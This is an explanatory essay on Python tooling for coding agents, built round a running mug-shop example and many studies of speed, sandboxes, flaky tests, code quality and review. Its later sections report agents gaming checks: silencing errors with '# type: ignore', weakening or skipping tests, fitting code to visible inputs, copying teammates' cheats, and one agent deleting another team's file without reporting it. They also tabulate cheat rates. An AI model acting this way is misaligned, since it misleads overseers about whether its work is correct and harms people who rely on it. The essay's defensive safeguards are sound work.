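The mug shop can get part of this benefit by running ty before pytest. In the example with 60 seconds of tests, suppose the check finds a fault in half of the 40 loops and the agent skips the tests in those loops. The task then takes 2,760 seconds instead of 3,960 with the old checker, and 1,840 instead of 3,040 with the new one. Changing the order saves 1,200 seconds with either checker, which is more than the 920 seconds saved by switching to the new checker alone.

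Combining commands saves model time. If the agent runs Ruff, ty and pytest separately, it needs three replies from the model. A single line that joins them with `&&` needs only one reply, and it stops at the first failure. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% whether it could send several actions at once or only one, but it averaged 127 seconds per task with several and 183 with one.

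### When faster loops don't help

The formula treats the number of loops and the model time as fixed, but both can change when the tools change. In another test in *cua-speedrun*, faster infrastructure cut the time spent in the computer environment from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task, but the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5.

Running code also adds very little in some cases. *To Run or Not to Run* compared agents that could run code freely with agents whose instructions forbade it and whose machines lacked the projects' packages. On 200 bug reports, Claude Code fixed 131 with free access and 127 without it, and took about half as long without it. Codex fixed 148 with free access and 147 without it, and the ban hardly changed its speed. Neither difference in fixes is statistically significant.

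Faster tests would have saved Claude Code time on these bugs without leading to many more fixes. But the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are old, and in more than half of the cases they made only one edit. An agent building a new feature across twenty files has more chances to learn from a failed run.

Even then, faster cycles can stop helping. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent that spent 20 hours writing a program to match the output of an existing one. In the first six hours, each cycle of editing and testing gained an average of 0.69 hidden tests. By then the program matched all 34 examples that came with the task, so the agent began to invent its own cases. In the last six hours, the average gain per cycle was 0.006. Cycles ten times as fast would have made almost no difference, because the agent was working on the wrong cases. In 4.3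 hours, a team of agents that divided the work by feature passed 143 of the 235 tests that the single agent still failed.

The value of speed is clearer when an agent has a deadline. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), three coding agents were asked to write tests. With a 60-second limit, their Python tests had an average pass rate of 5.5%. The pass rate rose sharply with more time because the agents could then run and repair the tests.

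### Finding a fault before more code depends on it

A check that takes a second can run after every edit. Suppose the model mistakenly changes the shop's `postage_price` function to return text, then writes five more functions that use the result. The model has one line to correct if ty runs after the first edit, but may have to revise all six functions if ty runs only at the end.

*Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in other languages, testing three open models on tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Between 24% and 37% of the attempts that produced a final change introduced at least one compiler error, and 30% to 74% of those still had errors at the end. In some, the agent had never compiled the faulty file.

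More than half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer, but after finding an error, the agents still spent an average of 93 to 207 seconds on it, depending on the model.

Trellis sends code to the compiler while the model is still writing it. When the compiler reports an error, Trellis goes back to an earlier point in the edit and has the model try again from there. This raised the share of files that compiled by 2.7 to 10.5 percentage points and the share of tests that passed by 2.0 to 6.7 points, but the number of fully solved tasks did not rise significantly. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the early error message from that of the automatic retries. In a separate comparison with the smallest model, adding retries to early feedback raised the compilation rate by 7.9 points, so the retries probably account for much of the gain.

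Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, came closer to isolating the effect of timing. They took unfinished Rust code, filled the gaps with placeholders and ran the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. If the compiler found an error that no continuation could avoid, the model received the message at once. In the alternative, the model received all of the compiler's messages together after finishing the file. Early messages led to fewer compiler errors and more correct programs for most of the seven models and two kinds of task.

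Stopping a model as soon as its code fails can also remove useful evidence. *Executing as You Generate* (2026) ran code while a model was writing it. On data-analysis tasks, the typical error occurred about 35% of the way through, so without early feedback the model wrote the other 65% with the error undetected. Stopping at the error could make the repair easier, but the later code sometimes showed how the program would use a package, which helped to diagnose a version mismatch.

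None of these experiments varied how often an agent ran a Python linter or type checker. SWE-agent's lint-checked editor is the closest test for Python, and its small gain could be due to chance. It is reasonable to expect some benefit from running ty after every edit, but these results aren't enough to estimate how much.

### Many sandboxes at once

A company that runs thousands of agents also pays for the machines. Each new sandbox takes time to start, which the formula leaves out. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, this time included preparing the container and starting Claude Code, but not downloading the images, which averaged 3.5 GB. Most of it was spent adjusting file ownership in the images. uv doesn't speed up that step, though a smaller image would.

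A language server adds start-up time. Xu found that Pyright needed about 15 seconds to read a project of just 19 files before it could list references reliably. This wait recurs whenever a task starts in a fresh sandbox, so running the checker once may be better for a short task.

Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on one machine. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent used about 185 MB while the model was working, but that tests and other commands could push a sandbox to between 2 and 4 GB. A 128 GB machine that reserves enough memory for every peak can therefore hold 32 to 64 agents, which would use less than 36% of its processor capacity. In one extreme case, a sandbox averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB for a second or two. Marsh reports that ty uses less memory, which could matter more here than its speed, but only if type checking rather than the tests causes the peak.

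These problems multiply during training, because a model makes thousands of attempts at coding tasks and each attempt needs somewhere to run code. Agent developers asked the Terminal-Bench (2025) team, which had made a benchmark of command-line tasks, how to spread their work over thousands of cloud containers. The team then built Harbor, a program that manages such containers for testing and training.

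Suppose a training run makes 10,000 attempts, 1,000 at a time, and a faster installer saves 20 seconds on each. The company saves about 56 hours of machine time, but the run finishes only 200 seconds sooner. The company could save most of that time with any installer by installing the packages once in an image and reusing it for each attempt.

### Telling the effect of an edit from chance

When a result changes after an edit, the agent needs to know whether the edit caused it. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. Suppose the mug shop adds a test that requests a real price from the carrier, whose server doesn't answer in one run out of twenty. Over 40 loops, the agent can expect two false failures and has an 87% chance of at least one. If it has just changed the invoice code, it may try to fix code that was already correct.

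The agent can run the test again. If failures are independent, both runs will fail by chance only once in 400 pairs. But if a server the test needs is down for an hour, both runs during that hour will fail, and each rerun takes time.

An agent doesn't need to rerun Ruff or ty on unchanged code. If the lockfile keeps the packages and the tool's version the same, and the settings haven't changed, a new diagnostic must come from a change in the code. Agents sometimes repeat checks anyway. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that ran the same test suite 22 times without changing the code, although the earlier results were already clear. It ran out of steps and failed the task. Zheng and colleagues found the same test command run at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with Haiku and 97% with GLM.

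Repeatable tools don't make the agent repeatable. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

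### How the machine changes the score

Unreliable tests and machines also affect agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks in May. The largest improvements came in tasks that agents had failed because outside software had changed, the machine had the wrong resources, or the instructions didn't match the tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher after the revision, with no change to the agent. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench corrected another 19 tasks, some because of flaky results.

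Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the effect of resources by running the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processor use. Under the strictest limit, the system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the amount recommended for its task.

| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
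|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use methods that had been impossible with less. In one statistics task, some models began by installing several large Python packages. With little memory, the container crashed during installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the calculation with Python's standard library and needed far less memory.

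The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of a lead of less than 3 points unless they know both agents had the same resources. The same caution applies to any test of uv or ty, because if one agent has a warm cache and more memory, its higher score may have nothing to do with the tool.

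Because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it evaluated its older models o3 and o4-mini, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

A deterministic checker that raises a false alarm will raise it on every run, so rerunning it can't reveal the mistake, and a model may treat the repeated result as confirmation. A faulty benchmark task can likewise reject the same good solution every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

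Repeatable mistakes are especially harmful in training because they push the model in the same direction each time, whereas random errors tend to average out over thousands of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes to reward a model for each step according to diagnostics from tools such as Pyright. It records the diagnostics so that researchers can replay the result exactly, which removes random errors from the reward. But if the checker regularly accepts a bad habit, such as hiding errors with `# type: ignore`, the model can still learn it.

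The mug shop's postage test uses an outdated stand-in for the carrier, so it can be consistently wrong, passing on every run while customers pay €665. The test that contacts the carrier fails without cause in one run out of twenty, but it would catch the wrong price in the other nineteen.

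## Faults that pass the checks

The mug shop now gives 10% off orders of €50 or more, and Codex writes this function for it:

```python
DISCOUNT_FROM = 50

def discounted(total: float) -> float:
    if total > DISCOUNT_FROM:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

uv runs the function in the right environment, and Ruff and ty have nothing to report. But ten mugs at €5 come to exactly €50, and the customer who buys them pays €50 instead of €45. The comparison should be `>=`. Both versions are tidy, correctly typed Python, and only the owner's request shows which one is right.

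Other faults get through in the same way. If the owner meant €50 of mugs, but the checkout code passes in a total that includes postage, a customer with €45 of mugs and €6.50 of postage gets a discount by mistake. The agent might also copy the calculation into the invoice code instead of calling the function, and then somebody has to remember to change the discount in two places. Or it might build a web page that shows any customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the address. Ruff's security rules detect known risky patterns, but they can't determine who should be allowed to see an invoice.

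General checkers miss most faults that depend on a particular project's requirements. Wynter ran nine free tools on the 31 planted defects, and together they found 8.

### Tests by the author of the fault

Suppose the agent adds two tests, `assert discounted(60) == 54` and `assert discounted(40) == 40`. Together they run every line of the function, and both pass. Only a test at exactly €50 exposes the fault. But an agent that misread "€50 or more" as "more than €50" could write `assert discounted(50) == 50`, which records the mistake as the correct answer.

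Many changes by agents get even less testing than this. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied Java and Python pull requests, proposed changes that a project can accept or reject. About three quarters of the original data set came from Codex. Half of the pull requests that changed a program's code left its tests unchanged. The researchers measured coverage for 1,664 accepted Python pull requests, and in 64.8% of them the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Where the agent had changed the tests too, coverage of its own code improved in only 22.5% of cases. Many of the new tests ran code other than the lines the agent had written. Error handling was among the least tested areas, with 81% of the lines in Python's `try` and `except` blocks untested.

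These figures have no human comparison, so the projects may simply have had poor tests to begin with. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for that explanation, though only for Java. The study compared 18,375 accepted pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. For changes of the same size in the same project, the odds that a pull request changed the tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. In the 95 projects the researchers could build, they found no difference between the two groups in how well the tests covered the changed program code.

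But the agents added new tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted old ones less often. That could be a problem for the shop's postage test, because somebody has to change its outdated stand-in. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed even though they no longer checked the right behaviour. A passing test gives the agent no error message to work from.

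### What happened to code after teams adopted agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had started to accept changes from agents with similar projects that had not. After adoption, warnings from a static checker rose by about 18%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the branches and nesting in code are to follow, rose by about 39%. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent also made 36% more commits. Those that had already used an AI code editor gained almost no speed, but their code still became more complex. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the adopters differed from the other projects before they began using agents.

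*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study of the AI code editor Cursor, sorts such warnings into 20 categories, 16 of which became more common after adoption. Warnings about badly chosen names, complex code, poor style and leftovers such as unused variables increased most, while those about type safety and security increased less. Ruff can fix many of the names and leftovers. It can also report an overly complex function, but somebody still has to redesign it.

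The averages hide large differences between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those that kept no AI instructions or settings with their code and by 27% in those that kept some. The researchers treat this link as a hypothesis, because careful teams may be more likely both to write instructions and to keep their code simple. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files made little difference to whether an agent solved its task, but they didn't measure complexity.

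A study of a single company gives a more favourable picture. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software firm whose technical chief had ordered staff to double output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

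These results don't necessarily contradict the open-source studies. A team undoes a change when somebody notices it broke something, but few customers would notice a missing €5 discount. Code can also work well while becoming harder to change. The researchers who studied the company acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, with no limit on spending and many new projects. In its older code, the gain in output was small and could have been due to chance.

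Direct counts of faults are less favourable to agents. A scan of 470 open-source projects, described in Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026), found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written changes as in human ones, although people made more typos and wrote more hard-to-test code. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports about 80% more cases of insecure deserialization in AI-assisted changes. Insecure deserialization is a fault in how a program turns incoming data back into objects, and in Python it can let an attacker run code. Neither comparison shows whether the AI had harder tasks.

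All of these studies cover work from before the newest models. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes leaving the newer GPT-6 Astra to work on a new version of Python for 35 hours without supervision. It used about 4 billion tokens and produced nothing he considered valuable. Ronacher suspects that OpenAI's training rewards the model for finishing long tasks and hardly penalises it for bad code. This is a guess based on one developer's weekend experiment, though he saw the same habits in his ordinary work with the model.

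### Removing the message instead of the fault

The proper repair for ty's error in the shop's refund code is to convert the clerk's text to a number. An agent with the instruction "make `ty check` pass" has easier options:

- add `# type: ignore` to the line
- change the annotation of `quantity` in `line_total` from `int` to `Any`
- turn off the rule in the project's settings

Each of these removes the error, but a refund for three mugs still comes out as 33333. Coding agents can take similar shortcuts with tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents weakening assertions, skipping tests and writing code that works only for the inputs in the visible tests.

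Nobody appears to have measured how often agents silence Ruff or ty in everyday Python projects. Counting `ignore` comments wouldn't settle the question, because some of them reasonably hide false alarms.

Wynter's experiment suggests how misleading a clean result can be. Without the commercial checker, Fable 5.1 removed the planted defects in 80% of its runs, but in almost half of those it also deleted all or part of the new feature. The closest Python example is the fake packages in Matter's experiments, but Matter had made the honest solution impossible.

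### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rates for individual models, which InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports, differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
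|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free disk space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it. The rates come from 25 set scenarios, so they don't measure how often the same models would hide a type error in the mug shop's code. They suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that Codex users with the newest model face less risk than most.

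An agent's behaviour can also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents which rarely cheated on programming problems when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Many copied a cheat even when the record showed it had been rejected. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test instead. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Opus model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the situation.

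Vaid's agents saw their teammates' recent answers, which is different from reading old code. Still, if the shop accepts a change in which `# type: ignore` hides a real bug, the next agent to open that file will see a shortcut that worked. The wording of instructions may also matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, many more agents cheated when they were told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted.

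### The hour a reviewer needs

A person who knows what the owner asked for can catch faults that no tool can. Reviewers also decide whether a project wants a change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of pull requests written by people. Projects rejected changes mainly because they were too large or because the project preferred another solution, rather than because the code was flawed.

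This kind of review takes time, and agents have left maintainers with less of it. Marsh mentioned an hour per change on Talk Python. At that rate, ten plausible pull requests a day would take one maintainer ten hours, more than a working day. Asking the contributor doesn't always help. Marsh described people who paste a maintainer's question into an agent and paste the answer back, so the maintainer is talking to a model whose user may not understand the change either. He admitted that he too had for a time submitted bad changes he believed were good.

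At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet for the same developer in the same month, an AI-written change was about as likely to get a human review as any other. Reviewers had less attention to give to all changes because there was more to read.

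Data from AI developers' public projects fit that explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. But for people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

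AI reviewers can read much more code than people can. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among pull requests with any recorded review, AI alone reviewed 58% of those written by agents and 53% of those written by humans. A model reviewing the discount function may catch the wrong comparison if it also has the owner's request.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

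A team can stop an agent from changing the rules used to check its work. In a Python project, `pyproject.toml` often contains both the list of packages, which the agent needs to edit, and the settings for Ruff and ty, which it usually doesn't. The team can therefore move those settings to `ruff.toml` and `ty.toml` and require the owner's approval for changes to either file.

It can do the same for existing tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested this with tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions. When they could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the ordinary versions recovered, though some still cheated by writing code that recognised the test's input. The models it tested are now old, and a complete ban on editing tests would also prevent an agent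 from correcting an outdated one like the postage test. The agent could instead propose the correction as a separate change for the owner to approve.

The final check should run on a clean machine that the agent doesn't control, with the owner's copies of the settings and protected tests:

```
uv sync --locked
uv run ruff check
uv run ty check
uv run pytest
```

This catches an agent that reported success without running the checks or relied on a package missing from the lockfile. It won't catch a suppression comment, because Ruff and ty respect those comments on any machine.

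The project needs limits on the comments that suppress errors. Ruff's rule PGH003 reports a `# type: ignore` that doesn't name a specific error, and ANN401 reports `Any` in a function's annotations. `ruff check --ignore-noqa` shows the messages that Ruff's `# noqa` suppression comments would otherwise hide. A project can also reject any change that adds to the number of suppressions unless a person approves the reason. These limits make shortcuts easier to see, but there seems to be no published test of how many bad changes they prevent. The best evidence for a similar check comes from Wynter's study, in which reporting deleted files greatly reduced the number of features that agents removed.

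Enforced rules are probably more reliable than written requests. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents ignored 67% of explicit instructions about logging, the recording of messages while a program runs. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to those messages. The study recommends automatic checks, such as linters.

Matter's experiments suggested that an agent also needs an honest way to stop when it can't pass a check. The shop's AGENTS.md could tell the agent to report any test it believes is wrong. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated less when honest agents warned that a test was faulty, although many still cheated once a teammate's cheat was on record as accepted.

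None of these measures would have caught the discount error, because Codex hadn't broken any rules or silenced any messages. The owner could have prevented it by adding two examples to the request: an order of €49 stays at €49, and an order of €50 drops to €45. Codex could then have turned both into tests before writing the function.
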